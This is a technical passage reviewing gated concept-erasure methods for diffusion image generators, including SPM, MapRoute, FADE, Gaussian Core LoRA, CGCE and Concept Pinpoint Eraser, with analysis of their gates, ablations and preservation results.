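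CivitAI uses SPMs to keep prohibited content out of its own image generator. It trains several adapters on separate concepts and merges them into one, as people do with LoRAs. The merged adapter can't have a separate gate value for each concept, so this setup probably doesn't use the gate described in the paper.

### Testing anchoring and the gate separately

Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey with and without each of the two safeguards, latent anchoring during training and the gate during generation. The columns for kept concepts give FID against the original model's images:

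| Safeguards | Mickey, CLIP error rate | Mickey, CLIP score | COCO FID | Snoopy | Spongebob | Pikachu | "Legislator" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.50% | 71.94 | 13.24 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Neither | 78.88% | 45.68 | 13.66 | 103.50 | 120.97 | 98.70 | 60.61 | 37.80 |
| Anchoring only | 35.12% | 53.67 | 13.12 | 50.33 | 57.35 | 42.69 | 27.29 | 16.52 |
| Gate only | 41.12% | 54.06 | 13.28 | 42.25 | 44.54 | 35.61 | 28.34 | 17.69 |
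| Both | 13.50% | 63.04 | 13.25 | 31.28 | 36.02 | 25.62 | 10.67 | 7.40 |

Without safeguards, a rank-1 adapter badly damages the concepts it should keep. Its FID is more than three times that of the complete system for Snoopy and almost six times as high for "legislator", which is unrelated to Mickey. Either safeguard alone cuts the FID of every kept concept by more than half. COCO FID barely differs between these versions.

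The gate alone protects the three cartoon characters better than anchoring does, while anchoring protects "dog" and "legislator" slightly better. That fits how anchoring works, since it rarely samples concepts close to the target.

Adding the gate to an adapter trained with anchoring lowers FID by a further 37% to 40% for the three characters, by 55% for "dog" and by 61% for "legislator". The smaller reductions for the characters are expected, because a similarity-based gate stays more open for concepts close to the erased one.

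### Preserved backgrounds or weaker erasure?

The scores for the target move the other way. The error rate on Mickey falls from 78.88% without safeguards to 13.50% with both.

Lyu and colleagues again argue that the background explains the lower CLIP scores. They think Mickey is gone in all four versions, and that the less protected ones score lower only because more of the background changes.

The error rate gives this argument some support because it counts images that CLIP matches to the replacement, which for SPM is the empty prompt by default. When Lyu and colleagues erased 20 Disney characters with ESD, the images drifted towards a few nearly empty backgrounds, which they say CLIP classifies as the replacement. An adapter can therefore score better by wiping out the whole scene than by swapping Mickey for another figure and keeping the scene.

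The other explanation is that the erasure really is weaker. Both safeguards limit the adapter, one by penalising changes during training and the other by scaling the adapter down, so some loss of strength would be unsurprising. With both in place, Mickey's CLIP score is 8.90 points below the unedited model's, compared with 26.26 points without either. A recogniser trained on cartoon characters, or human raters, could determine which explanation is correct.

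A version that erases the target less may preserve other concepts better partly because its adapter is weaker. Comparing versions with similar scores on the target avoids this problem. Anchoring alone and the gate alone give Mickey almost the same CLIP score, and the gate has the higher error rate, yet it also has the lower FID for all three neighbouring characters. On these measures, then, the gate's advantage over anchoring doesn't come from weaker erasure.

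### Why the gate changes Mickey's scores at all

Adding the gate lowers Mickey's error rate from 35.12% to 13.50% for the anchored adapter and from 78.88% to 41.12% for the unanchored one, although according to the formula the gate shouldn't affect Mickey's scores. Each test prompt puts the concept's name into a template, as in "a photo of one Mickey", so the prompt contains all of the name's tokens, the token share is 1 and g is 1. At g = 1, each layer computes exactly what it would without a gate.

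Lyu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their point about backgrounds concerns what the scores mean and can't explain why two identical computations would produce different images. They themselves write, when discussing failures, that a prompt containing "Mickey" activates the adapter.

The Mickey adapter seems to have run at full strength in the test with two targets and at a lower strength in the ablation. With the Snoopy and Mickey adapters installed together, Mickey's error rate is 39.50% and the CLIP score is 52.04. The Snoopy adapter can't account for the gap, because on its own it leaves Mickey at 2.88% and 71.52, almost the same as the unedited model. The two-target results are much closer to those of the anchored adapter without a gate, as the formula predicts for g = 1.

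One possible reason is that the ablation used only the similarity. RamailoTech says its version can match by similarity alone, token share alone, or both. With similarity alone, g would be below 1 for prompts that name Mickey but unchanged for Spongebob and Pikachu, whose names presumably share no tokens with Mickey's. Their FIDs are indeed close in the two tests, at 36.02 and 36.52 for Spongebob and 25.62 and 26.69 for Pikachu.

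The size of the drop is plausible too. Anchoring alone lowers Mickey's CLIP score by 18.27 points, and adding the gate reduces the drop to 8.90. If the drop were proportional to the gate value g, g would be about 0.49, close to the 0.46 of the Van Gogh prompt. The same calculation without anchoring gives 0.68, so the estimate is rough.

The stored name could also have been "Mickey Mouse", which appears as the target elsewhere in the paper. A prompt with only "Mickey" would then have a token share of 0.5. But this would explain the two-target result only if the stored name differed between the tests. The adapters may also come from separate training runs. Gate values for the test prompts would show which explanation is right, but Lyu and colleagues don't report them.

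If the ablation did run the Mickey adapter below full strength, the two-target test better reflects how the complete system performs. In that test, the error rate on Mickey is slightly higher than with anchoring alone, and the FIDs for Spongebob and Pikachu are 36% and 37% lower, even with a second adapter installed. This would mean that the gate reduces spillover considerably without weakening erasure.

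### Gate values above 1

Lyu and colleagues introduce g as an estimate of the probability that the target appears in the prompt, but in practice it sets the adapter's strength and can exceed 1. They recommend doubling it for artistic styles, so a prompt that names Van Gogh gets a value of 2, and they also use 2 for nudity.

Doubling g has the same effect as doubling v_sig in every layer. Training uses the adapter only at a strength of 1, so neither the erasing loss nor the anchoring loss controls what happens at 2. Any small change the adapter makes to a kept concept also doubles in each layer.

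In the invented Van Gogh prompts, doubling the adapter's strength helps when the gate misses the description of the painter, but makes things worse when the gate opens by mistake for the delivery van. If the description has a similarity of 0.4, the strength rises from 0.4 to 0.8. For the delivery van, it rises from at least 0.5 to at least 1, the normal strength for a prompt that names the target.

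Lyu and colleagues say that doubling doesn't compromise other concepts. When they erased Van Gogh, the CLIP score for the artist fell from 74.01 to 51.80, while the scores for four other artists fell by 1 to 2 points. They compared the images with the original model's, using 400 images per artist:

| Method | Van Gogh, CLIP score | Picasso, FID | Rembrandt, FID | Warhol, FID | Caravaggio, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
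| SPM | 51.80 | 35.39 | 56.12 | 60.71 | 62.20 |
| ESD | 50.64 | 94.88 | 93.35 | 124.43 | 90.54 |

SPM lowers Van Gogh's score almost as much as ESD does and affects the other artists far less. But the comparison doesn't include SPM at normal strength, so it can't show the drawbacks of doubling the strength.

When a prompt only implies nudity, the gate value has to come from similarity. The setting of 2.0 could then mean two things. If it multiplies the gate value, a prompt with a similarity of 0.3 gets a strength of 0.6. If it replaces the gate value, the adapter runs at double strength on every prompt, including harmless ones, and there is effectively no gate. Lyu and colleagues label one of their nudity examples "2.0× scaled", which suggests that it is a multiplier.

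## Choosing adapters by prompt similarity or by a fitted region of prompts

SPM gives every adapter its own gate value, and the published formula has no cut-off below which an adapter switches off. Two designs from 2026 also use the whole prompt but choose adapters differently. MapRoute ranks the installed targets by similarity to the prompt and runs the adapters for the highest-ranked targets. Gaussian Core LoRA fits a region to prompts about its target and runs its adapter for prompts inside that region.

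### A mapper for each target

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MapRoute*, place the adapter between the text encoder and the U-Net. They call it a mapper. It is a small network of three layers, each a matrix multiplication followed by a smooth nonlinear function, plus a normalisation step. If E(c) is the encoder's output for a concept c, the mapper M should compute

M(E(c)) = E(replacement) if c is the target, and E(c) otherwise

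The U-Net then receives the replacement's encoding and generates the replacement. Training compares only text encodings, so it needs no images or noise predictions. It takes 13.3 minutes per target on one A100, compared with 1.2 hours for an SPM.

In the first of two training stages, the mapper learns to change nothing. Li, Liang and colleagues built a dictionary of 15,000 concepts from the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of images with text. It holds the 10,000 most frequent single words and the 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases, after they removed unsafe entries and near-duplicates (pairs with a cosine above 0.9). The loss is

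L_stage1 = average over the dictionary of ‖M(E(c)) − E(c)‖²

After ten passes through the dictionary, the mapper reproduced 1,000 random vectors with a mean squared error of only 0.000001. This test came before the mapper had learned to erase anything.

The dictionary is supposed to cover whatever a prompt can express, on the theory that CLIP represents content roughly as a weighted sum of simple concepts. If the mapper were linear, leaving all 15,000 entries unchanged would also leave every weighted sum of them unchanged. The entries almost certainly span all 768 dimensions of the encoding, so the target is itself such a sum, and a linear mapper couldn't erase it. The abstract calls the mapping linear, but each layer contains a nonlinear function, which avoids this problem. It also means that preserving the entries no longer guarantees preserving their combinations, so a mapper that leaves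 "lemon" and "bowl" unchanged may still alter a sentence about a bowl of lemons.

The second stage teaches the erasure while rehearsing the identity:

L_stage2 = L_learn + α · L_keep1 + β · L_keep2

- L_learn is the average of ‖M(E(target)) − E(replacement)‖².
- L_keep1 is the dictionary loss from the first stage.
- L_keep2 is the same loss over 8,578 personal names. Li, Liang and colleagues took 10,000 records of people with an occupation from Wikidata, an open database, and kept those with English names.

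Both weights are 1, and each step samples two thousand entries for the preservation losses. The names are included because celebrities and artists resemble one another more than they resemble most dictionary words.

These averages give any single neighbour little protection. Each dictionary word has a weight of 1/15,000 in L_keep1. Li, Liang and colleagues represent an object class by ten related words, so each of those has a weight of 1/10 in L_learn, 1,500 times as much. A neighbour that is treated like the target therefore adds little to the loss, although a flexible network can often satisfy both terms.

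The related words can also include concepts other than the target. The example command for "airplane" on MapRoute's code page lists "flying", "helicopter" and "spacecraft" among the words to turn into "vehicle". Whenever that mapper runs on a request for a helicopter, it is designed to remove the helicopter. The object test wouldn't reveal this, because it only checks whether nine other classes, such as cats and ships, are preserved.

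Li, Liang and colleagues say that the choice of replacement hardly matters. They successfully erased Cameron Diaz with each of four replacements: Andrew Garfield, Bruce Lee, the style of Akos Major, and a truck. Their evidence concerns erasure, whereas Bui and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that the replacement matters a good deal for spillover. The replacement may affect spillover less with a mapper, because its training includes so many kept concepts, but sample images of the erased person can't be used to test this. An unrelated replacement also gives users the wrong kind of image, such as a picture of a truck when they asked for a portrait.

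### Removing parts of the training

The ablations in the main paper cover the preservation losses and the number of layers:

| Version | Target object recognised | Synonyms recognised | Kept objects recognised | Erased style, CLIP score | Kept styles, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mapper | 0.50% | 0.92% | 99.53% | 16.85 | 26.13 |
| Without the dictionary loss in stage two | 5.44% | 5.87% | 19.49% | 13.21 | 11.43 |
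| Without the name loss | – | – | – | 18.50 | 26.02 |
| Two layers | 7.54% | 5.88% | 16.33% | 12.21 | 12.53 |
| Four layers | 0.43% | 0.87% | 99.46% | 16.91 | 26.02 |

When the mapper is trained without the dictionary loss, CLIP recognises fewer than a fifth of the kept objects. The mapper has lost the identity it learned in the first stage, and the model now draws little that CLIP can recognise, so the low accuracy on the target isn't successful erasure. The same happens with a two-layer mapper, and a fourth layer adds 50% more parameters for no clear gain.

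No run in the main paper skips the first stage. Since the second stage minimises the same dictionary loss, the first may do little more than give it a better starting point. The name loss was meant to protect other people and artists, but oddly, dropping it barely changes the score for kept styles and makes the erased style slightly more visible. The obvious test would be on kept celebrities, which the table leaves out.

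### Ranking targets always selects some of them

MapRoute's gate computes the cosine similarity between the prompt and each target's name, then selects the mappers for the K most similar targets. The gate value g is 1 for these mappers and 0 for the rest. The selected mappers run one after another on the encoded prompt.

The gate values therefore always add up to K, if at least K mappers are installed. The code page gives an example with four mappers, for "cat", "truck", "Brett Whiteley" and "Van Gogh", and K = 2. The prompt is "A photo of a cat", so the gate has to open for one of the other three as well. The table uses the same four targets with invented similarities, and adds a rule that opens every gate with a similarity above 0.6:

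| Prompt | Cat | Truck | Whiteley | Van Gogh | Two highest | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a cat" | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.35 | cat, truck | cat |
| "a bowl of lemons" | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | cat, truck | none |
| "a cat on a truck in the style of Van Gogh" | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.75 | Van Gogh, cat | cat, truck, Van Gogh |

If a prompt asks for m of the installed targets, ranking causes at least K − m false openings when m is smaller than K, and at least m − K missed openings when m is larger. For a harmless prompt m is 0, so all K openings are false. The result would be the same even if all the similarities in the lemon row were close to zero, because ranking compares the targets only with one another.

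A false opening does no harm if the "cat" mapper returns the lemon prompt unchanged, which is the purpose of rehearsal. Ranking also limits how many mappers can do damage, since with 50 installed and K = 2, only two process a given prompt. But those two have the targets most similar to the prompt, so they are probably the most likely to alter it. For example, a request for Superman would go through the mapper for Batman.

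With only one mapper installed, there is nothing to rank, and the mapper runs on every prompt. Tests with a single target therefore measure the mapper alone, without a working gate. The results are still very good. With Adam Driver erased, a face detector recognised him in none of the images, and it recognised 100 other celebrities 91.16% of the time, compared with 91.12% for the unedited model. With 50 celebrities erased, it recognised none of them, and it recognised the kept celebrities 90.16% of the time, compared with 91.22% for the unedited model. Li, Liang and colleagues don't say how many of the kept celebrities were among the 8,578 names used in training, so it is unclear how far the single-target result extends to unfamiliar names.

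They also don't report a test of K in the main paper, although K determines how many false openings each prompt gets. Rerunning the 50-celebrity test with K at 1, 5 and 50 would show how much the routing contributes. If the kept faces survived equally well at K = 50, the gate would not be helping to preserve them.

### Adding a threshold for each target

Ranking answers the question of which target is nearest. To leave a harmless prompt alone, a gate also has to check whether any target is near enough, and that requires a threshold. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, use one in a system that erases 16 concepts from a video generator. They compare every token of the prompt with every token of the target's name and take the highest similarity, s. The gate value is

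g = σ((s − τ) / T)

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At s = τ the gate is half open, and a smaller T makes the change from closed to open more abrupt. The system skips any adapter with g below 0.05. Taking the best-matching token avoids a weakness of SPM's similarity, which can be low for a long prompt even when it names the target.

To set τ, Li, Deng and colleagues score 30 prompts that ask for the target and a pool of prompts that shouldn't open the gate, made up of 500 neutral prompts and 30 requests for each of the other targets. If the two groups' median scores are more than 0.10 apart, they set τ halfway between the groups and T to a quarter of the gap. If "halfway" means halfway between the medians, the median request for the target gets g = σ(2) = 0.88 and the median prompt in the pool gets σ(−2) = 0.12. The second value is above the cut-off of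 0.05, but nearly half of the pool consists of requests for other targets, and ordinary prompts probably score lower. Li, Deng and colleagues say that most harmless prompts open no adapter.

When the medians are only 0.02 to 0.10 apart, τ is set at the 90th percentile of the pool, so a tenth of the pool gets a gate value of 0.5 or more. Below 0.02, the adapter is disabled, and every request for its target becomes a missed opening. This happened for one target, the tench (a freshwater fish), but it made little difference because the video model draws a duck when asked for a tench.

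The thresholds range from 0.228 for Picasso to 0.561 for Van Gogh. A similarity of 0.4 would open Picasso's gate almost fully and leave Van Gogh's nearly closed, so one threshold for all targets would work badly. Closing every gate doesn't restore the original model, because the system also permanently edits the attention weights.

### Fitting clusters to a broad target

A single name is a poor reference point for a target such as violence, which covers street fights, battlefields and much else. In *Gaussian Core LoRA*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead describe such a target by a set of prompts. They build 1,000 prompts from templates, subjects such as "two people" and modifiers such as "in a violent confrontation". For each prompt, they average the token vectors from the text encoder, subtract the mean over all target prompts, and keep only the directions that account for 95% of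 the variation, which gives a short vector z.

They then fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping clusters. Each cluster k has a centre μ_k, a variance in each direction, and a share π_k of the prompts. They chose the number of clusters using a standard criterion that penalises extra ones, which gave three for hate, four for sexual content and five for violence.

The clusters matter because they seem to need different corrections. Gong and colleagues computed how each prompt would change the adapter's weights during training. For violence, the average cosine between two such changes was 0.21 within a cluster and 0.06 across clusters. A fixed adapter has to average over these demands. Theirs inserts a small matrix C between the two low-rank matrices:

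y = Wx + g(z) · B C(z) A x

An ordinary LoRA corresponds to C being the identity matrix. Here a small network adjusts C in each layer according to the prompt's membership in each cluster:

membership in k = π_k N_k(z) / [π_1 N_1(z) + π_2 N_2(z) + …]

N_k(z) is the density of cluster k at z. The memberships add up to 1 for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the target. For a prompt far from all the clusters, every density is tiny, but dividing by their sum removes that information and leaves only their ratios, which can become more extreme with distance. Like MapRoute's ranking, the memberships therefore don't show whether a prompt is related to the target at all.

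The gate adds the missing check. It starts with the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far z is from a cluster's centre relative to the cluster's spread:

d_k(z) = sum over directions i of (z_i − μ_k,i)² / σ²_k,i

Each cluster gets a radius τ_k, the value of d_k that covers a chosen percentage of the target prompts, weighted by their membership in that cluster. The percentage is 90% for hate and harassment and 95% for the other five kinds of unsafe content. The gate then takes the smallest ratio of distance to radius:

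r(z) = min over k of d_k(z) / τ_k

g(z) = σ((1 − r(z)) / 0.2)

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose two clusters have equal weight. Cluster A is centred at (0, 0) with variances of 4 and 1, so it is wide. Cluster B is centred at (6, 0) with variances of 1 and 4, so it is tall. In a two-dimensional Gaussian, 95% of points have a squared Mahalanobis distance below about 6, so both radii are 6.

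A prompt at (2, 1) has

d_A = 2²/4 + 1²/1 = 2

d_B = (2 − 6)²/1 + 1²/4 = 16.25

The prompt's ratio is r = 2/6 = 0.33, which gives g = σ(3.33) = 0.97. The prompt lies inside cluster A, so the gate opens almost fully.

A prompt at (0, 5) has

d_A = 0²/4 + 5²/1 = 25

d_B = (0 − 6)²/1 + 5²/4 = 42.25

The prompt's ratio is r = 25/6 = 4.17, and g = σ(−15.8), which is about one ten-millionth. The prompt is far outside both clusters, so the gate is closed.

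Because the two clusters have equal weights and equal areas, membership in A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(d_B − d_A)/2)). The table adds two more prompts, both at a straight-line distance of 3 from the centre of A:

| z | d_A | d_B | Membership in A | r | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 16.25 | 99.92% | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| (0, 5) | 25 | 42.25 | 99.98% | 4.17 | 0.0000001 |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 9 | 96.7% | 0.38 | 0.96 |
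| (0, 3) | 9 | 38.25 | over 99.99% | 1.50 | 0.08 |

The unrelated prompt at (0, 5) gets a more confident membership than the real request at (2, 1). The adapter would apply cluster A's correction at full strength to both if membership alone controlled it. The last two rows show why the gate uses Mahalanobis distance. Cluster A extends further sideways than upwards, so a point 3 units to the side is well inside it, but a point 3 units above is outside.

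The gate is half open at the edge of a region, where r = 1. With more dimensions, typical target prompts sit closer to that edge. In 50 dimensions, a prompt at the median distance from a Gaussian's centre has r = 0.73 and g = 0.79, whereas in two dimensions g is 0.98. Gong and colleagues train the adapter with the gate in place, so the adapter can compensate for a lower g by producing a larger output.

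### What the region can miss

Only target prompts determine the radius, so developers know roughly what share of the training prompts falls outside the region, but they have no estimate of how many harmless prompts fall inside it. FADE's calibration uses both target and harmless prompts.

The step that shortens the vectors may discard information that the gate needs. It keeps the directions in which target prompts differ and may remove what they have in common, because that varies little. Suppose every violent prompt has the form (a, b, 1) and its harmless rewrite is (a, b, 0). The third number never varies among the violent prompts, so the method removes it, and both prompts get the same z and the same gate value. Real encodings are less tidy, but a harmless prompt about the same people in the same place could open the gate for the same reason.

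Training offers some protection here. A language model rewrites each target prompt to remove the target concept. The adapter learns to make the model's noise prediction for the original prompt match the unedited model's prediction for the rewrite, and to leave the prediction for the rewrite unchanged. The rewrites serve as anchor concepts close to the target, where SPM's latent anchoring rarely samples.

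A region fitted to many targets can also cover the space between them. Gong and colleagues used one adapter and 30 clusters in a test with 50 erased celebrities, so not every person can have a separate cluster. The erased celebrities include Ronald Reagan, Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, and the kept ones include Jimmy Carter and John F. Kennedy. A cluster wide enough for several American presidents could easily include a kept one too. Gong and colleagues report that kept identities survive, but this may be because of the adapter rather than the gate.

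### Tests of the fitted region

Gong and colleagues erased seven kinds of unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.5, using one adapter for each. They generated 400 images per kind from I2P, a set of user prompts that tend to produce such content, and counted the images that a classifier called Q16 flagged as unsafe. On average across the seven kinds, 4.6% of images were flagged, compared with 33.1% for the unedited model and 5.0% for Prototype-Guided, the best competing method. The paper's headline improvement of 7.95% is relative and amounts to 0.4 percentage points, or fewer than two images in 400. Prototype-Guided did slightly better on hate, harassment and shocking content.

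The advantage in preservation is larger. COCO FID was 22.6, compared with 26.5 for Prototype-Guided. The CLIP score on COCO captions was 27.4, compared with 26.1 for the best rival on that measure and 28.6 for the unedited model. If the gates had stayed closed, the CLIP score would have remained at 28.6, so they apparently open, at least partly, for some everyday captions.

No experiment removes the gate. The closest thing to an ablation varies the percentage of target prompts that each radius covers, with violence as the target:

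| Coverage | Images judged unsafe | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.8% | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| 95% | 5.5% | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| 97.5% | 5.3% | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| 100% | 5.5% | 24.1 | 25.3 |

Expanding the region from 90% to 95% of the training prompts removes about five unsafe images in 400 and lowers the CLIP score by 0.8. Expanding it to 100% removes no more unsafe images and lowers the score by another 1.8. At 100%, the radius reaches the most distant training prompt, so a few outliers can inflate the region. The unsafe rate stays at 5.5% between 95% and 100%, which suggests that the remaining leakage comes mostly from the adapter. But I2P prompts come from users and the training prompts come from templates, so some I2P prompts may lie outside even the largest region.

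Adding clusters also makes the gate open for more prompts, since a prompt needs to be near only one cluster. For violence, COCO FID rose from 21.8 with three clusters to 23.2 with five and 25.1 with seven. The share of unsafe images fell from 7.8% to 5.5% and then rose to 5.8%.

The adjustable matrix C has a clearer effect than the gate's radius. An ordinary LoRA left 15.3% of violence images unsafe. Choosing C by the single most likely cluster reduced this to 9.5%, and blending clusters by membership reduced it to 5.5%.

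Gong and colleagues also show how the two kinds of failure add up. Let Y be 1 if a prompt really asks for the target and 0 if it doesn't, and let C* be the ideal correction. The error in the gated correction is then

gC − YC* = g(C − C*) + (g − Y)C*

The first term is the adapter's error and the second is the gate's. Membership affects only C, so it can't prevent the gate from opening when it shouldn't. Measuring both terms would require knowing C*. Even without it, we could learn a lot from the gate values for I2P prompts and COCO captions, but the paper doesn't report them.

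### A trained classifier as the gate

A developer can also train a classifier to decide whether a prompt asks for the target. Nguyen and Patel (2025) do this in *CGCE* with 1,000 pairs of prompts written by language models. In one pair, for example, the first prompt asks for a nude subject and the second asks for the same subject without mentioning nudity. The classifier compares each token of the encoded prompt with the tokens of a short description of the target, gives more weight to the tokens that match best, and outputs a probability. The gate opens if the probability is above 0.5. Because the classifier trains on both kinds of prompt, it learns the boundary between them from examples, whereas Gaussian Core LoRA has to infer the boundary from target prompts alone.

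When the gate opens, CGCE changes the prompt's encoding step by step to lower the classifier's probability. CGCE has no adapter, but the same classifier could switch one on and off.

Nguyen and Patel report how often the gate is wrong, which neither MapRoute nor Gaussian Core LoRA does:

| Text encoder | Nudity prompts detected | Harmless COCO captions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.22% | 7.18% |
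| T5 | 99.71% | 11.32% |

The gate rarely fails to open when it should, but it opens wrongly often enough to matter. If one prompt in a thousand requested nudity and the rest resembled COCO captions, the CLIP version would open wrongly about 72 times for every correct opening.

With CLIP, the classifier flagged 2,154 of 30,000 harmless captions. On those captions, the CLIP score fell from 31.81 to 30.68, slightly below the 30.82 of ESD, which has no gate. Nguyen and Patel call the effect minimal, and their sample images look similar before and after. If all other captions kept their original images, the average over the full set would fall by 0.08. The reported average fell by 0.28, from 31.31 to 31.03, so wrongly opening the gate on these captions accounts for less than a third of the loss.

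Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 barely changes the COCO scores or the share of I2P images with nudity, which goes from 4.62% to 4.73%. Nguyen and Patel explain that the classifier gives unsafe prompts a probability very close to 1. If it gives equally high probabilities to the harmless captions it flags, only better training data will remove those errors, not a stricter threshold.

The training data seem to have worked well for Van Gogh's style. Images in other artists' styles were identical to the original model's, with a perceptual difference of 0.00, compared with 0.23 for ESD, so the gate evidently stayed closed for all of them. The instructions for writing the training pairs give Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio as examples of harmless alternatives, so the classifier had similar concepts to learn from.

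A classifier can also catch requests that never name the target, which SPM's formula handles badly. Nguyen and Patel had a language model write 100 prompts, each about 60 words long, that imply nudity without explicit terms. On these prompts, the safeguard reduced the share of FLUX images containing nudity from 78% to 8%.

CGCE's gate is either open or closed. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) describes a graded version that estimates how strongly the target is present in the prompt and subtracts a matching amount of the target's vector from the encoding.

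## Gates on text tokens inside the attention layers

Each token has its own key and value in the cross-attention layers, so it can also have its own gate value instead of sharing one with the whole prompt. Concept Pinpoint Eraser (Lee et al.) trains an adapter with a per-token gate for W_K and W_V. AdaVD and its successor, Uni-AdaVD, calculate an edit to the values and gate it, without any training.

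### What a linear edit costs

Replacing W with W + ΔW in these layers is the same as adding a linear module. If the columns of E are the vectors of a prompt's m tokens, the module's output is ΔW E. Lee and colleagues prove that the change in the layer's output is at most

sum over attention heads of C₁‖ΔW_K E‖ + C₂‖ΔW_V E‖

The constants depend on the original weights and on the upper limits the proof assumes for the size of the text and image features. A kept concept is therefore safe if ΔW E is small for its prompts.

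For the average change, they assume the same kind of clusters as in the SPM formula. If Gaussian cluster r has a share π_r of the kept concepts, a mean μ_r and a variance σ_r² in every direction, then for any linear edit

average of ‖ΔW E‖² = m (Σ π_r σ_r²) ‖ΔW‖² + Σ π_r ‖ΔW μ_r‖²

As with SPM, an edit can avoid the means but not the term with ‖ΔW‖², which depends only on the edit's size.

The trade-off appears with two correlated vectors, a target at (1, 0) and a neighbour at (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8. A third vector, (0, 1), represents an unrelated concept. A rank-1 edit changes the output for x by β·x times a fixed vector, and β·x must be 1 for the target.

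| Edit | Target | Neighbour | Unrelated concept | ‖β‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| β = (1, −1.33) | 1 | 0 | −1.33 | 2.78 |
| β = (1, 0) with a gate | 1 | under 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |

A linear edit can spare the neighbour completely, but only if its vector β is longer and tilts away from the neighbour. The edit then moves the unrelated concept farther than the target, in the opposite direction. In general, sparing one neighbour multiplies the smallest possible ‖β‖² by 1/(1 − cos²). For Batman and Superman, whose names have a cosine of 0.89, the factor is 4.8. The gate in the last row, σ(100(β·x − 0.9)), where σ is the logistic function, separates the target from its neighbour without tilting β.

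The theorem gives an upper limit on the change in the layer's output. The actual change may be much smaller, so the theorem doesn't prove that every linear edit does visible harm. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that kept concepts vary equally in every direction. If they hardly vary in some directions, an edit confined to those directions does them little harm, and SPEED preserves celebrities fairly well by looking for such directions.

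An ideal gate would avoid the trade-off by setting g to 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. ΔW could then be as large as erasure requires, and the average change to kept concepts would be zero. Lee and colleagues call such a gate infeasible and train an approximation.

### Reading each word in context

Their example of a hard case is erasing Bill Clinton while keeping Bill Murray. In CLIP's text encoder, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so "Bill" has the same vector in "a portrait of Bill Clinton" and "a portrait of Bill Murray". A gate that read each token separately would have to treat "Bill" the same way in both prompts.

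Concept Pinpoint Eraser therefore mixes the tokens again before it computes a gate value. For token i it calculates

ẽᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ eⱼ

gᵢ = σ(v · ẽᵢ)

new key or value = W eᵢ + gᵢ · BA ẽᵢ

A small attention step with two trained matrices of rank 16 computes the weights aᵢⱼ, which add up to 1 for each token and can include later words. The vector v is also trained. Suppose v gives "Bill" a score of 0, "Clinton" 6 and "Murray" −8, and the new vector for "Bill" is 20% "Bill" and 80% surname. The score for "Bill" is then 4.8 in the Clinton prompt, which gives a gate value g of 0.99, and −6.4 in the Murray prompt, which gives 0.002. Without the mixing, g would be 0.5 in both prompts.

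The end-of-prompt marker also gets a gate value. This is useful because Lu and colleagues found that the marker can carry enough information about "puppy" for the model to generate one. The formula has no threshold, so a score of 0 leaves the gate half open, and training has to push the scores of kept concepts well below zero.

All cross-attention layers share the gate, so a token's gate value is the same throughout the network. Each key and value projection has its own correction BA, usually of rank 1. Each target adds about 75,000 parameters, roughly a third of them in the gate. If a model has several targets installed, each token receives only the correction with the highest gate value.

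### Training the gate with its adapter

The erasing loss has the same form as SPM's but compares keys and values instead of noise predictions. The replacement is "a person" for celebrities and "real photograph" for artistic styles. Training needs only text encodings and the projection matrices, so the basic version of an adapter trains in less than two minutes on one A6000 graphics card.

The attention anchoring loss limits the gated correction R for anchor concepts:

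L_att = average of ‖R(anchor)‖

The constants C₁ and C₂ from the theorem set the anchoring loss's weights for keys and values. C₁ is much larger, so training protects the keys more strongly. The loss penalises the product of gate value and correction, so a low loss can mean either that the gate is closed or that BA produces little for that anchor.

Lee and colleagues found that training on a fixed list of anchors made the adapter overfit to them, so they added random noise to the encodings of two anchors and trained on a random blend of the pair. With 50 celebrities erased, this raised recognition of kept celebrities from 86.73% to 88.26% and left recognition of the erased ones at 0.37%. Ten times as much noise raised recognition of kept celebrities to 89.53%, but it also raised recognition of the erased ones to 23.56%. The noisier anchors probably spread into the region of the targets, so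 the loss that preserves the anchors also preserved the targets.

A selective gate can also become too narrow, because it sees only a few ways of asking for the target. The robustness training looks for the gaps:

1. With the adapter frozen, it learns 16 small vectors to add to the target's encoding. Each one should bring the keys and values back to what the original model computes for the target.
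2. With those vectors frozen, it retrains the adapter to erase the target both with and without them, while still applying the anchoring loss.

For celebrities, the procedure has five erasing stages, with a new search before every stage but the first, and the total time rises to seven minutes per person. For styles, it has ten stages and takes 14 minutes.

### Erasing 50 celebrities or 100 styles

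Lee and colleagues' 50-celebrity test, run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 25 images of each person, also covers 100 artistic styles and 64 characters that the model should keep:

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Kept celebrities recognised | Kept styles, CLIP score | Kept characters, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 91.35% | 90.86% | 28.96 | 29.14 |
| Concept Pinpoint Eraser | 0.37% | 88.26% | 29.01 | 29.27 |
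| MACE | 3.29% | 84.64% | 27.25 | 27.47 |
| UCE | 0.09% | 34.42% | 20.41 | 19.53 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 7.30% | 10.39% | 26.65 | 25.82 |

Only UCE leaves fewer erased faces, and it destroys most of the others. MACE comes closest overall.

Some of the kept celebrities were also anchors. The paper prints the anchor list for one target, Hugh Jackman, and it includes Keanu Reeves, Jason Statham and six others from the kept group. The 88.26% may therefore be too high for celebrities who were not anchors. The styles and characters, which the celebrity adapters did not use as anchors, are a cleaner test, and their CLIP scores hardly change.

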